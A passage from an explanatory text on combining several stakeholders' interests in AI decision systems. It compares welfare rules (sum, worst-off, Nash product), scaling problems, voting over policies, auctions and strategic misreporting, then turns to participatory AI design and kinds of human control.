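The sum of the groups' rewards counts every point of benefit equally, whoever receives it. It is the easiest to compute, because a planner can add up the rewards at each step and solve an ordinary MDP. However, maximizing the sum can leave one group with almost nothing if the others gain enough.

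The worst-off rule, which draws on the philosopher John Rawls, protects the group that does worst. But it would also give up any gain to the other groups, however large, for a tiny gain to that group. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that some versions relax the rule for this reason.

The Nash product multiplies the groups' values, so doubling one group's value makes up for halving another's. A value near zero for any group lowers the whole product, which discourages neglect but doesn't guarantee equality. In an example from *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the rule ranks values of 10 and 1 above values of 3 and 3, because the first pair's product is 10 and the second's is 9.

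### Three policies and two groups

In this invented example, two groups score three policies.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | **11** | 2 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 9 | **4** | **20** |
| C | 2 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 14 |

The sum picks A, and the other two rules pick B. Now suppose group 2 had used a scale with numbers ten times as large.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Worst-off | Product |
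|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 20 | 29 | **9** | 180 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 45 | 5 | **200** |
| C | 2 | 70 | **72** | 2 | 140 |

Group 2's preferences have not changed, but the sum now picks C, the group's favorite. The worst-off rule picks A, the group's least favorite, because group 2 now looks well off under every policy. The Nash product still picks B because all three products have grown by the same factor.

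The three rules belong to one family. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) writes it, for $n$ groups with positive values, as

$$f(V, p) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i V_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the average, which makes the same choice as the sum. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Nash product (strictly, its $n$th root), and as $p$ falls toward minus infinity, it becomes the worst-off rule. With the first table's numbers, A wins when $p$ is above about 0.19 and B wins below that. People who can't agree on $p$ could therefore compare A and B directly. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* proposes computing small portfolios of policies so that people can compare them in this way.

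### Units and zeros

Adding up people's rewards is difficult because their ratings and choices don't reveal a common unit. If one person rates policies from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 100, the second doesn't necessarily care more. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that behavior can't reveal the right scale either, because doubling a person's reward function leaves that person's best policy unchanged. But the doubling may change which policy has the highest total reward across people.

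The Nash product avoids the problem of units but depends on where each group sets the zero of its scale. If group 2 in the first table adds 10 to all its scores, perhaps to count a benefit it gets under every policy, the products for A, B and C become 108, 70 and 34, and A wins. If group 1 adds 10 instead, they become 38, 60 and 84, and C wins. Neither change affects how the sum ranks the policies, because every total rises by 10.

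*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) uses results from social choice theory to match each rule to the comparisons it requires.

| Rule | What the groups' numbers must have in common |
|---|---|
| Sum | The unit, though each group can have its own zero |
| Worst-off | The level, so that a 4 means being equally well off in any group |
| Nash product | A benchmark outcome that counts as zero for everyone |

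If every group has its own unit and its own zero, no rule can both prefer whatever everyone prefers and rank any two outcomes by the scores of those two alone. The benchmark makes the Nash product possible by letting the ranking depend on more than those scores. In the version Shilov and colleagues give, every option must be at least as good for every group as the benchmark. This is hard to arrange in a forest, where one group's worst outcome may be another's favorite. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) instead measures gains from the average of a party's options. In the first table those averages are about 5.3 and 4.3, and no policy beats both averages.

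A common fix is to rescale each group's scores so that its worst policy gets 0 and its best gets 1. A and C then tie for the highest total at 1, and B gets 0.83. But *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rescaling lets an irrelevant option change the result. Suppose someone adds a policy D that is worth 0 to group 1 and 2 to group 2. Neither group prefers D to any other policy, but group 1's scale now starts at 0 instead of 2, which raises C's total to 1.22. Someone who wanted C could therefore make it win by adding a policy that nobody would choose.

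Even when everyone's losses are measured in the same units, the choice of rule remains open. In an example from Hall and colleagues, solar panels produce more electricity than the local grid can carry, so the operator has to limit their output. The operator could minimize the total loss, which uses the most renewable energy, or minimize the largest individual loss, which treats access to the grid as a public good. A third option, equivalent to maximizing the Nash product, never cuts anyone off completely and might reassure potential investors in panels.

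### Fair on average or fair in each run

In a sequential problem, a planner must also decide whether to apply the rule to averages or to each run separately. Suppose the scores in the first table are certain, and a coin toss decides between A and C. On average the groups get 5.5 and 4.5, more than each would get under B, but every run leaves one group with only 2. The worst-off rule therefore selects the coin toss when applied to averages and B when applied to each run.

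*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends judging each run when only a single run matters, and judging averages across runs when the policy will run many times. Averages may be good enough for a food rescue service, which makes thousands of similar decisions, whereas a policy for a forest's next century will run only once. The two methods always agree for the sum of the groups' rewards, but finding the best policy under the other rules generally requires specialized algorithms.

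### Voting over infinitely many policies

Voting avoids the problem of units because it uses only each group's order of preference. The models in Pittsburgh could rank every available pantry, but an MDP has infinitely many policies if policies can choose actions at random, so Alamdari and colleagues measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting the policies in it.

They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of state and action. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid shape called the occupancy polytope. A policy's rank for group $i$ is the share of the volume that the group likes no better:

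$$F_i(\pi) = \frac{\text{volume of policies } \pi' \text{ with } V_i^{\pi'} \le V_i^{\pi}}{\text{volume of all policies}}.$$

Changing the unit or zero point of a group's rewards does not change this share. In the simplest case, with one kind of fire and two possible actions, a policy is just the probability of letting a fire burn, so the possible policies form a line from 0 to 1. Home owners prefer a policy that lets 30% of fires burn to 70% of the policies on the line, and ecologists prefer it to 30% of them.

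Some guarantees from ordinary voting still hold. However many groups there are, there is always a policy that every group ranks at least as high as about 37% ($1/e$) of all policies. The center of gravity of the shape is one such policy, but it is the same whatever the groups want. The researchers' max-quantile rule therefore searches for the policy whose lowest rank from any group is as high as possible. On the line, this policy lets half of the fires burn.

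Large coalitions also keep a proportional veto. If 60% of the participants prefer the same set of policies to the proposed one, and that set fills slightly more than 40% of the volume, they can block the proposal. There is always at least one policy that no coalition can block this way. However, finding the policy that is the favorite of the most participants becomes intractable in general, even approximately.

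Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five simulated stakeholders each cared about a different warehouse, and the researchers gave each stakeholder's rewards a random scale. The table shows how equal the results were and the geometric mean of the stakeholders' values, with each value rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

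| Rule | Gini index (0 = equal) | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Borda, using volumes | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 |

With ten stakeholders who cared about random sets of warehouses, the differences were smaller, but both volume rules still did better than the sum and the worst-off rule. The results show how much damage arbitrary scales can do, but not whether volumes are better than simpler remedies, because the sum and the worst-off rule were applied to raw rewards. A fairer test would have included the sum of rescaled rewards and a policy chosen by the Nash product.

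Volumes also depend on how the designer describes the actions. Suppose the designer splits "suppress" into "suppress from the air" and "suppress from the ground", and neither group cares which one crews use. The line of possible policies becomes a triangle, and a larger share of the policies in it involve a lot of suppression. The max-quantile policy then lets about 29% of fires burn instead of 50%, although the forest and the groups' interests haven't changed.

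### A framework that chooses among rules

Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, present a participatory framework that compares several rules before settling on one. It handles single decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and works as follows:

1. For each actor, a model learns to give a reward between 0 and 1 to any combination of circumstances, action and outcome.
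2. Another model predicts how likely each outcome is after each action.
3. The framework combines the two into an expected reward for every actor and action.
4. Several "compromise functions" each select an action from these expected rewards.
5. A user picks measures of success, such as accuracy, profit or equal treatment of demographic groups, and gives each a weight. The framework adopts the function with the best weighted score on past data.

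For actor $i$, action $a$ and circumstances $x$, the expected reward in step 3 is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i(a \mid x)] = \sum_o P(o \mid x, a)\, R_i(x, a, o).$$

Suppose an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying a loan in full, a 10% chance of repaying part of it and a 20% chance of repaying nothing. If the bank's rewards for these outcomes are 1, 0.4 and 0, its expected reward for granting the loan is 0.74.

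The compromise functions include the worst-off rule, the Nash product, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which calculates the share of its own possible gain that each actor gets and maximizes the smallest share. Another, proportional fairness, maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the rewards and always selects the same action as the Nash product.

Vineis and colleagues tried the framework on two datasets. The first contained real loans from Lending Club. The actors were a bank, an applicant and a regulator, and the possible actions were to grant the loan, grant a lower amount or refuse. There were three repayment outcomes. The second dataset came from a study of home visits to infants, with the children's later test scores as the outcome. A healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent had to decide which families should get visits.

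The researchers report the results as charts, averaged over four runs. In the lending case, strategies that followed a prediction or a single actor's reward usually had the highest accuracy, while the compromise functions tended to treat demographic groups more equally. Making the bank and the applicant more selfish increased the conflict between performance and fairness and made lending more cautious. In a workshop paper on the same framework, *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, the researchers add that better predictions did not clearly change how well the compromise functions performed relative to the other strategies.

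In both experiments, the researchers wrote rules to imitate typical stakeholders' rewards and added random noise. No actual bank, borrower, regulator or parent supplied a reward. The framework can incorporate people's views, but it can also run without consulting anyone. The researchers warn that hand-designed rewards can misrepresent disadvantaged people, and they leave active elicitation to future work.

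The problem with policy D also arises in step 5. The framework rescales each measure using the worst and best results among the listed strategies, then adds up the weighted scores. Adding one bad strategy to the list could therefore change which of the others wins. The user who sets the weights has considerable power and doesn't have to be one of the actors.

### Bidding for control

Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*, let objectives compete while the system is running. Each objective has its own policy, which bids for control at regular intervals. The highest bidder chooses the actions until the next auction. A penalty proportional to the bid discourages exaggeration, so a winner that pays for its bid $b_i$ gains

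$$G_i - \rho\, b_i,$$

where $G_i$ is what control is worth to objective $i$ and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty.

In one test, a robot had to feed up to eight wandering cats before they disappeared. The score, the number of cats fed minus the number missed, averaged 72.5 when the penalty applied to all bidders and 49.4 when it applied only to the winner. The best single policy trained on all the cats scored 51.8. Without a penalty, every policy overbid and the robot did worse.

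These objectives are tasks, and trained policies place the bids, so the experiment provides little evidence about negotiation between groups of people. If each group had its own bidder, the scaling problem would return. Multiplying a group's reward by 10 would multiply $G_i$ by 10 without changing the penalty for a given bid, so the group could outbid everyone else. Shabadi and Mallik deliberately use this effect in another test, where some cats have higher priority. They also acknowledge that one very urgent objective can win control even when serving several less urgent ones would do more good.

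Auctions suit people better when everyone has a limited budget. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving people tokens that they can't buy or sell. In its main example, drivers bid tokens each day to use a highway's priority lanes. The winners pay, and the system redistributes the payments among the users. A driver who treats every trip as urgent soon runs out of tokens, even if they are wealthy. Elokda and colleagues show that in many such settings, self-interested bidding maximizes the Nash product of people's long-run rewards.

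Bidding with saved tokens could work for surplus food, where a pantry that skips one delivery can bid more for the next. It would work badly when a fire threatens a 300-year-old stand of pines, because a group that loses the trees can't use its saved tokens to get them back.

### Reasons to misstate a preference

Changing the units of a group's scores doesn't change which option wins under the Nash product, but people can still gain by misreporting their preferences. In the first table, group 2 can report scores of 1, 1 and 7 instead of 2, 4 and 7. The products become 9, 5 and 14, and group 2's favorite, C, wins. If group 1 responds by reporting 9, 1 and 1, the products are 9, 1 and 7, so A wins and B, the compromise, comes last. Members of the Winterthur committee used a milder tactic when they withheld points from projects that already had strong support.

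Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how people can gain by misreporting their preferences to systems that learn rewards from their comparisons. In one of their examples, adapted here to a forest, one person cares only about clean air and another only about healthy trees. The first policy achieves half of what is possible on both, while the second achieves three quarters on air and nothing on trees. If both people are honest, the first policy has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. But if the person who cares about air pretends to dislike healthy trees as much as the other likes them, their opinions on trees cancel out and the second policy has the higher total.

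Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single dishonest person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Making a method strategyproof, so that nobody can gain by lying, also severely limits how good its worst-case result can be. With $k$ people, that result is at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value, or a tenth for ten people.

An older theorem by Aanund Hylland, which Elokda and colleagues discuss, helps explain why. A strategyproof rule that never picks a dominated outcome must draw a person at random and choose what that person wants. In the first table, this means A or C but never B. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) defends a similar result for a different reason, that having one's preferences represented is valuable in itself. It gives each party an equal share of the policy's probability, which can go only to that party's favorite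 options. People who prefer a compromise to sometimes getting their favorite option may disagree.

Using medians partly protects against people who lie about their weights. Suppose five people give smoke weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. If the last person claims a weight of 5 instead, the average rises from 0.62 to 1.44, but the median stays at 0.6. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median weight for each feature and choose a policy cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. They prove a limit on how much anyone can gain by lying, which roughly halves when people answer four times as many questions. The result also holds for MDPs.

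The proof assumes that a policy can set every feature independently, so that reducing smoke, for example, never requires making the forest less healthy. Most of the disputes in earlier sections arise because improving one feature worsens another. The method also needs many people for the median to come close to the average, so it would be of little use to two organizations bargaining over a forest.

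Alamdari and colleagues suggest that people would find it harder to lie about their rewards if a system learned those rewards from their behavior, since they would have to act out the lie. That may be true of drivers or shoppers, but most homeowners have never managed a forest fire, so the system would have no behavior of theirs to learn from.

### Should participants choose the rule?

Choosing between these rules is a judgment about fairness, and the people affected by the result have a good claim to make it. Hall and colleagues write that industry norms and conventions largely drive such design choices today. Shilov and colleagues write that even deciding which comparisons between people to allow can be political. Participants have handled similar questions before. In Pittsburgh they helped decide how many votes each group should have, and in Winterthur they divided the budget between individual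 votes and shared goals.

The main argument against letting participants choose the rule is that people who can see the scores will choose the one that gives them the policy they want. Group 1, seeing the first table, would argue for the sum. None of the three rules gives group 2 its favorite policy, so it would argue about the units. A majority could choose a rule that lets it ignore a minority. Participants would also need a way to settle disagreements about the rule. In Pittsburgh, the researchers averaged people's answers about the voting weights, but somebody had to choose averaging too.

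Participants could avoid some of this by choosing a rule before anyone computes the scores. They could try the rules on invented cases without knowing which group they would belong to, and so learn what each rule does without learning who wins. They would have to settle the units, the zero points and the list of options at the same time. Otherwise, a group that disliked the result could reopen the question by changing one of them.

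## Who sets the choices and who has the last word

Participants who agree on a rule for combining their interests can apply it only to the objectives and options they are given. A general objection to participation interfaces is therefore that the people who build them can collect everyone's views and still keep the power, because they decide what the interface asks and what happens to the answers. Robertson and Salehi's point about people who dislike all the choices is one version of this objection.

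The problem can arise even in a program meant to be democratic. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to participate in generative AI. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) draws on interviews with some of the teams and identifies several largely unspoken assumptions behind the program: that participation had to be scalable, take a single form and concern a single model, and that a representative public should reach consensus on abstract principles. Someone who objected to how one employer in one town used the model would have had trouble raising that objection in such a process.

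Companies' own efforts had similar limits. *Going public* (2023) concluded that AI companies' piecemeal approach gave participants no decision-making power. The paper drew on 12 interviews from autumn 2022, nine of them with practitioners at major AI companies.

### A count of 80 projects

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Fernando Delgado and colleagues measured how much say participants usually had. They searched leading AI conferences and the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive, and found 80 papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. Two of the researchers coded each paper on why people took part, what was open to discussion, who took part and how. For each question, they placed the project on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the process.

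| What the researchers counted | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| People helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| People helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| People had input into the model type, features, objective or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
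| People could decide against using AI | 0 |

The two counts of eight are separate, so they may not refer to the same projects. The work on user interfaces covered, for example, how the system explained its outputs.

The survey's count of zero is limited evidence because the survey included only papers that described the design of an AI system. It would probably have missed a project in which residents decided against AI. It also covered only computing research published by 2023, so it is good evidence about the early years of participatory AI but not about what agencies and companies do in 2026.

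Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Another admitted that their team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out those it most wanted to benefit. *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, an earlier version of the study, reports that some public-sector interviewees worked under laws that required AI risk assessment tools, so people could discuss how to use the tools but not whether to use them.

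Delgado and colleagues argue that having some participation is not always better than having none, because a token exercise can take the place of a more meaningful one. The warning is fair, but a two-hour session that does not replace anything better may still be worth holding.

### Participation without power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) first point out that machine learning already depends on participation. Photographers and online workers supplied and labeled the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset that helped launch modern image recognition. People who use Google Maps or solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots also produce useful data. Many of these contributors get no pay or acknowledgment, and often nobody has asked for their consent, so taking part doesn't by itself give people power.

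Consultation doesn't necessarily do so either. Experts hold a short series of workshops and leave, with no commitment to the people they consulted. When cities require workshops before approving a project, the workshops can become performances whose results the experts ignore.

Sloane and colleagues use "participation as justice" to mean a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. They think this is hard to combine with the business model of machine learning. A company profits by taking a product to new places without a proportional increase in costs, while a partnership needs new work in each place. The company may therefore pay for participation early on and then sell the product to people who never took part. Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation-washing", in which the language of participation hides such an arrangement.

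The Pittsburgh dispatch tool illustrates the problem of scale, since gaps in the data from other areas kept food insecurity out of its ranking. The argument about scale applies less to a national forest or an organ registry, where a public body makes rules for one place or population and has no new markets to enter. The larger risk there is that the agency will ignore what people tell it.

Sloane and colleagues don't oppose participation. They recommend asking people for consent and paying them, designing each consultation for its setting, and making long-term commitments. They also propose a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation. Such a database would be valuable because few teams have a reason to publicize their own failures.

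### The case against democratizing AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, disagree with this position but describe some of the reasoning behind its five objections:

1. The call rests on weak grounds. Power needs democratic legitimation if, for example, it is coercive or has pervasive effects on people's lives. But AI always operates as part of an institution, such as a welfare agency, and the institution already has the power.
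2. It is redundant, because it overlaps with existing governance, such as legislation.
3. It takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice. The most marginalized people lack the time, money and connections to take part.
4. It is morally shortsighted. Popular participation overlooks some moral problems and creates others.
5. It is the wrong remedy. People call for democratization because of injustices such as discriminatory hiring software, but wider participation won't necessarily correct them.

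Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. The dispute over lung transplants supports this proposal, because a simple rule about the timing of public comments would have let patients respond before the new weights took effect, without any new software.

In reply to the first objection, Wielinga and Buijsman argue that social media companies have such pervasive effects only because of their algorithms. They answer the redundancy objection by arguing that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law that requires watermarks on AI-generated work doesn't settle whether companies may replace their translators. They add that civil servants in Dutch municipalities have introduced algorithms without a policy decision by the government. To make participation less of a burden, they suggest paying participants and involving them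 mainly in governance, which takes less effort than design.

Their answer to the fifth objection has less support. They say that a process which effectively represents oppressed groups is likely to help against injustice, but offer no evidence from a case where it did. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on better results, is that listening to the people a decision affects and taking them seriously is part of treating them as equals.

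*The urban right to AI* (2026) answers the worry about cost by proposing that cities spend more on participation where an AI system carries more risk. It also proposes that residents have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and that experts work within those limits. This division of labor works only if experts show residents what technical choices do, because choices like the steep rating curve in the kidney formula can change what residents decided without their noticing.

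Whether to democratize AI is still debated. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight skeptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks. The objection that it is redundant seems strongest where a public agency already has open procedures that people can use. It is much weaker for a company like Pinterest, whose users have no vote on its objectives.

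### How far McGregor's reply goes

McGregor, citing Sloane and colleagues, expected participation interfaces to be controversial where the stakes differ greatly between groups. He argued that without them "the status quo ante will persist", and forests would continue to suffer ecological damage, explosive fire seasons and timber losses. He did not spell out what this means for power, but if nobody builds a tool for negotiating the weights, an analyst or agency will probably go on setting them alone.

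This is a good answer to critics who compare an interface with an ideal democracy, since the realistic alternative is often a formula that no outsider sees. But the losses McGregor lists come from bad policies, and an agency could reduce them with a better optimizer without consulting anyone, so they are a stronger argument for optimization than for participation.

The status quo can also change without an interface, as it did when the Forest Service ordered full suppression in 2026. And an interface could reinforce an existing imbalance if an agency used it to present its own preference as the public's.

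McGregor conceded that interfaces don't settle who holds the power to decide. Among the works he cited was *Power to the People?* (2022), which argues that democratic institutions and laws are better than participation for some decisions, particularly those that involve coercive law enforcement. McGregor claimed only that an interface makes decision makers better able to accommodate everyone's interests. This helps an organization that wants to share power, as 412 Food Rescue did to some extent, but it doesn't make an unwilling one share it.

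### Decisions that come before the interface

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses social choice theory to identify the points at which people could share control over an AI system. Several of these points come before anyone can use an interface. The last column adds examples from the cases above.

| Decision | How people could make it together | Example |
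|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the system | Agree on tests that it must pass before anyone uses it | The lung committee's condition that deaths on the waiting list must not rise |
| Which data to use | Choose the mix of data types and exclude harmful ones | ARMMAN's practice of not recording caste or religion |
| What kind of model to use | Veto models with unacceptable properties | The Deschutes decision tree, which ignored a fire's location |
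| Which objectives to offer | Vote on objectives and measures of success | The Deschutes rewards, which left out burned houses |
| How much each group counts | Ask a deliberative council advised by experts | The 46% of votes for 412 Food Rescue's staff |

For the first decision, people could vote on a small set of measures and take the median of their proposed limits, so one extreme answer has little effect. Because organizations often reuse AI systems, Bachmann and colleagues want each new use to be approved separately. They also expect disputes over whether a finished system has passed its tests, and suggest that people may need to decide this together too.

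The choice of model type is harder to open to public participation, because developers can easily dismiss public opinion by pointing to technical requirements. One solution is for experts to first limit the list to models that can do the job, and for other groups to then rule out those they find unacceptable.

A group may also need to count for more in some decisions than in others. A council could decide how much each group counts, but someone has to choose its members, and Bachmann and colleagues leave open how to identify the stakeholders.

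They also treat the company that controls the system as separate from the stakeholders because the company ultimately decides what the system does. The framework can therefore show a company where to share control but can't force it to. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) presents the complementary Democracy Levels Framework, which distinguishes levels of participation from minimal consultation to substantial collective control. Bachmann and colleagues point out that it doesn't say which decisions people should make democratically.

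### Affected but not consulted

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) uses the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems and feel their effects but have no direct relationship with them. Examples include Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI's threat to their jobs, and Reddit moderators who made more than 8,000 forums private to protest the company's data deals with AI companies.

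Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 12 such people, among them researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs:

1. People have enough information to decide whether to take part.
2. They can freely agree or refuse.
3. They can shape both the results and the terms of their own participation.

Nobody can reach a higher level of participation without the levels below it. The patients whose records went into the lung simulator, for example, influenced a national policy but had no say in it.

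Many of the people missing from the projects in earlier sections are primary stakeholders, because the decisions affect them directly. Most pantry clients in Pittsburgh did not know about the rescue organization, so they had not reached the first rung. The mothers in ARMMAN's program had consented but had not reached the third rung.

People on the lowest rung are difficult to study. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and forums for moderators, which would not reach people who don't know that an AI system affects them. A project could at least publish a list of the groups it left out and its reasons, so that others can object on those groups' behalf.

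### Four kinds of control

"Human control" of an AI system can mean several things, and a group can have one kind without the others.

| Kind of control | What people can do | Evidence that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the options | Add or remove objectives, actions and data, or reject the system | The final system includes something they added or lacks something they rejected |
| Setting the balance | Decide how much each objective or group counts | Different answers from them lead to different decisions |
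| Overruling a result | Replace a decision that the computer proposed | The replacement stands even when the organization in charge disagrees |
| Reopening the decision | Make the organization reconsider it later | A request from outside has led to a new decision |

The number of people consulted is poor evidence of how much control participants have over the options. A public log showing what happened to each proposal and why would be better. If the log showed that the builders had accepted new chart colors but refused every new objective, participants would have had very little control. Wielinga and Buijsman similarly recommend recording participants' views so that others can check whether those views had any effect. The Winterthur committee's eight impact fields are a good sign, since the members agreed on them before anyone rated a project.

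**Setting the balance.** Bachmann and colleagues suggest a way to test this by treating the AI system as a voting rule. Write the system's output as

$$Y = f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n),$$

where $X$ is the case to decide and $P_i$ is what stakeholder $i$ has asked for. An auditor can run the system with and without these requests. If everyone prefers the output without them, the system is using them badly. If the output never changes, it is ignoring them. Equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everyone also treats everyone equally. Many AI systems give varying answers to the same question, so the auditor needs to compare many runs.

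The auditor can also check whether taking part ever harms someone. Participation is safe for stakeholder $i$ if

$$f(X, P_1, \dots, P_n) \succeq_i f(X, P_1, \dots, P_{i-1}, P_{i+1}, \dots, P_n),$$

which means that $i$ likes the output at least as much when the system includes $i$'s request. (The formula printed in the paper has the two sides reversed.) The share of test cases in which this holds gives a score for the system.

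Leaving a group out can still mislead us about its influence. In the invented food vote, the pantry beat the shelter by 111 points to 108. The pantry still wins if we remove the volunteers, the recipient organizations or the donors, which suggests that none of these groups matters. But if the volunteers had ranked the pantry last instead of second, the shelter would have won with 108 points, ahead of the school program with 100 and the pantry with 92. No change by the recipient organizations alone, or by the donors alone, would have altered the winner. An auditor should therefore test changes to people's answers as well as deletions.

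One decision is not enough to judge by, because any group can lose occasionally. Bachmann and colleagues discuss a standard of proportionality over time, under which a group with a given share of the votes should be able to influence at least that share of the decisions. If the invented vote came out the same way for every donation, groups that together have 54% of the votes would never get their first choice, which would fail this standard.

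People who can overrule an algorithm's result may seldom do so. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People saw the algorithm as fairer when they could explore other divisions, discuss them and change the result, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. The participants may have valued being heard, or they may have found the algorithm's division hard to improve.

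Neither a low number of changes nor a feeling of fairness shows whether people had real control. Better evidence is a case in which people overruled a result and the organization had to accept their decision. It also matters who did the overruling. Dispatchers in Pittsburgh could disregard the vote, and the transplant network's Board could reject its committee's advice. Humans had the last word in both cases, but the people affected had not necessarily chosen them.

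**Reopening the decision.** The 2023 survey included 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, and 57 of those involved people only once. Delgado and colleagues warn that a model trained on those answers can become outdated as people change their minds. A promise to review the system is weak protection if only the system's owner can start the review. It would be better to set a fixed review date or a trigger, such as a rise in deaths, and to give outsiders the right to demand a new decision.

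*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* defines contestability as a property of systems that both permit public challenges and respond to them. A complaint form only permits challenges. Taking public comments on lung weights already in force makes the system contestable only if the Board is willing to change the weights in response. The later correction for patients with blood type O shows that the network could revise a policy when the results were bad, but not whether patients could have forced it to.

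Reopening matters most for policies that last a long time. The Deschutes study used a 100-year planning horizon, and many of the people who would live with such a policy have not been born. They can't help choose its objectives now, so they can influence it only by changing it later.
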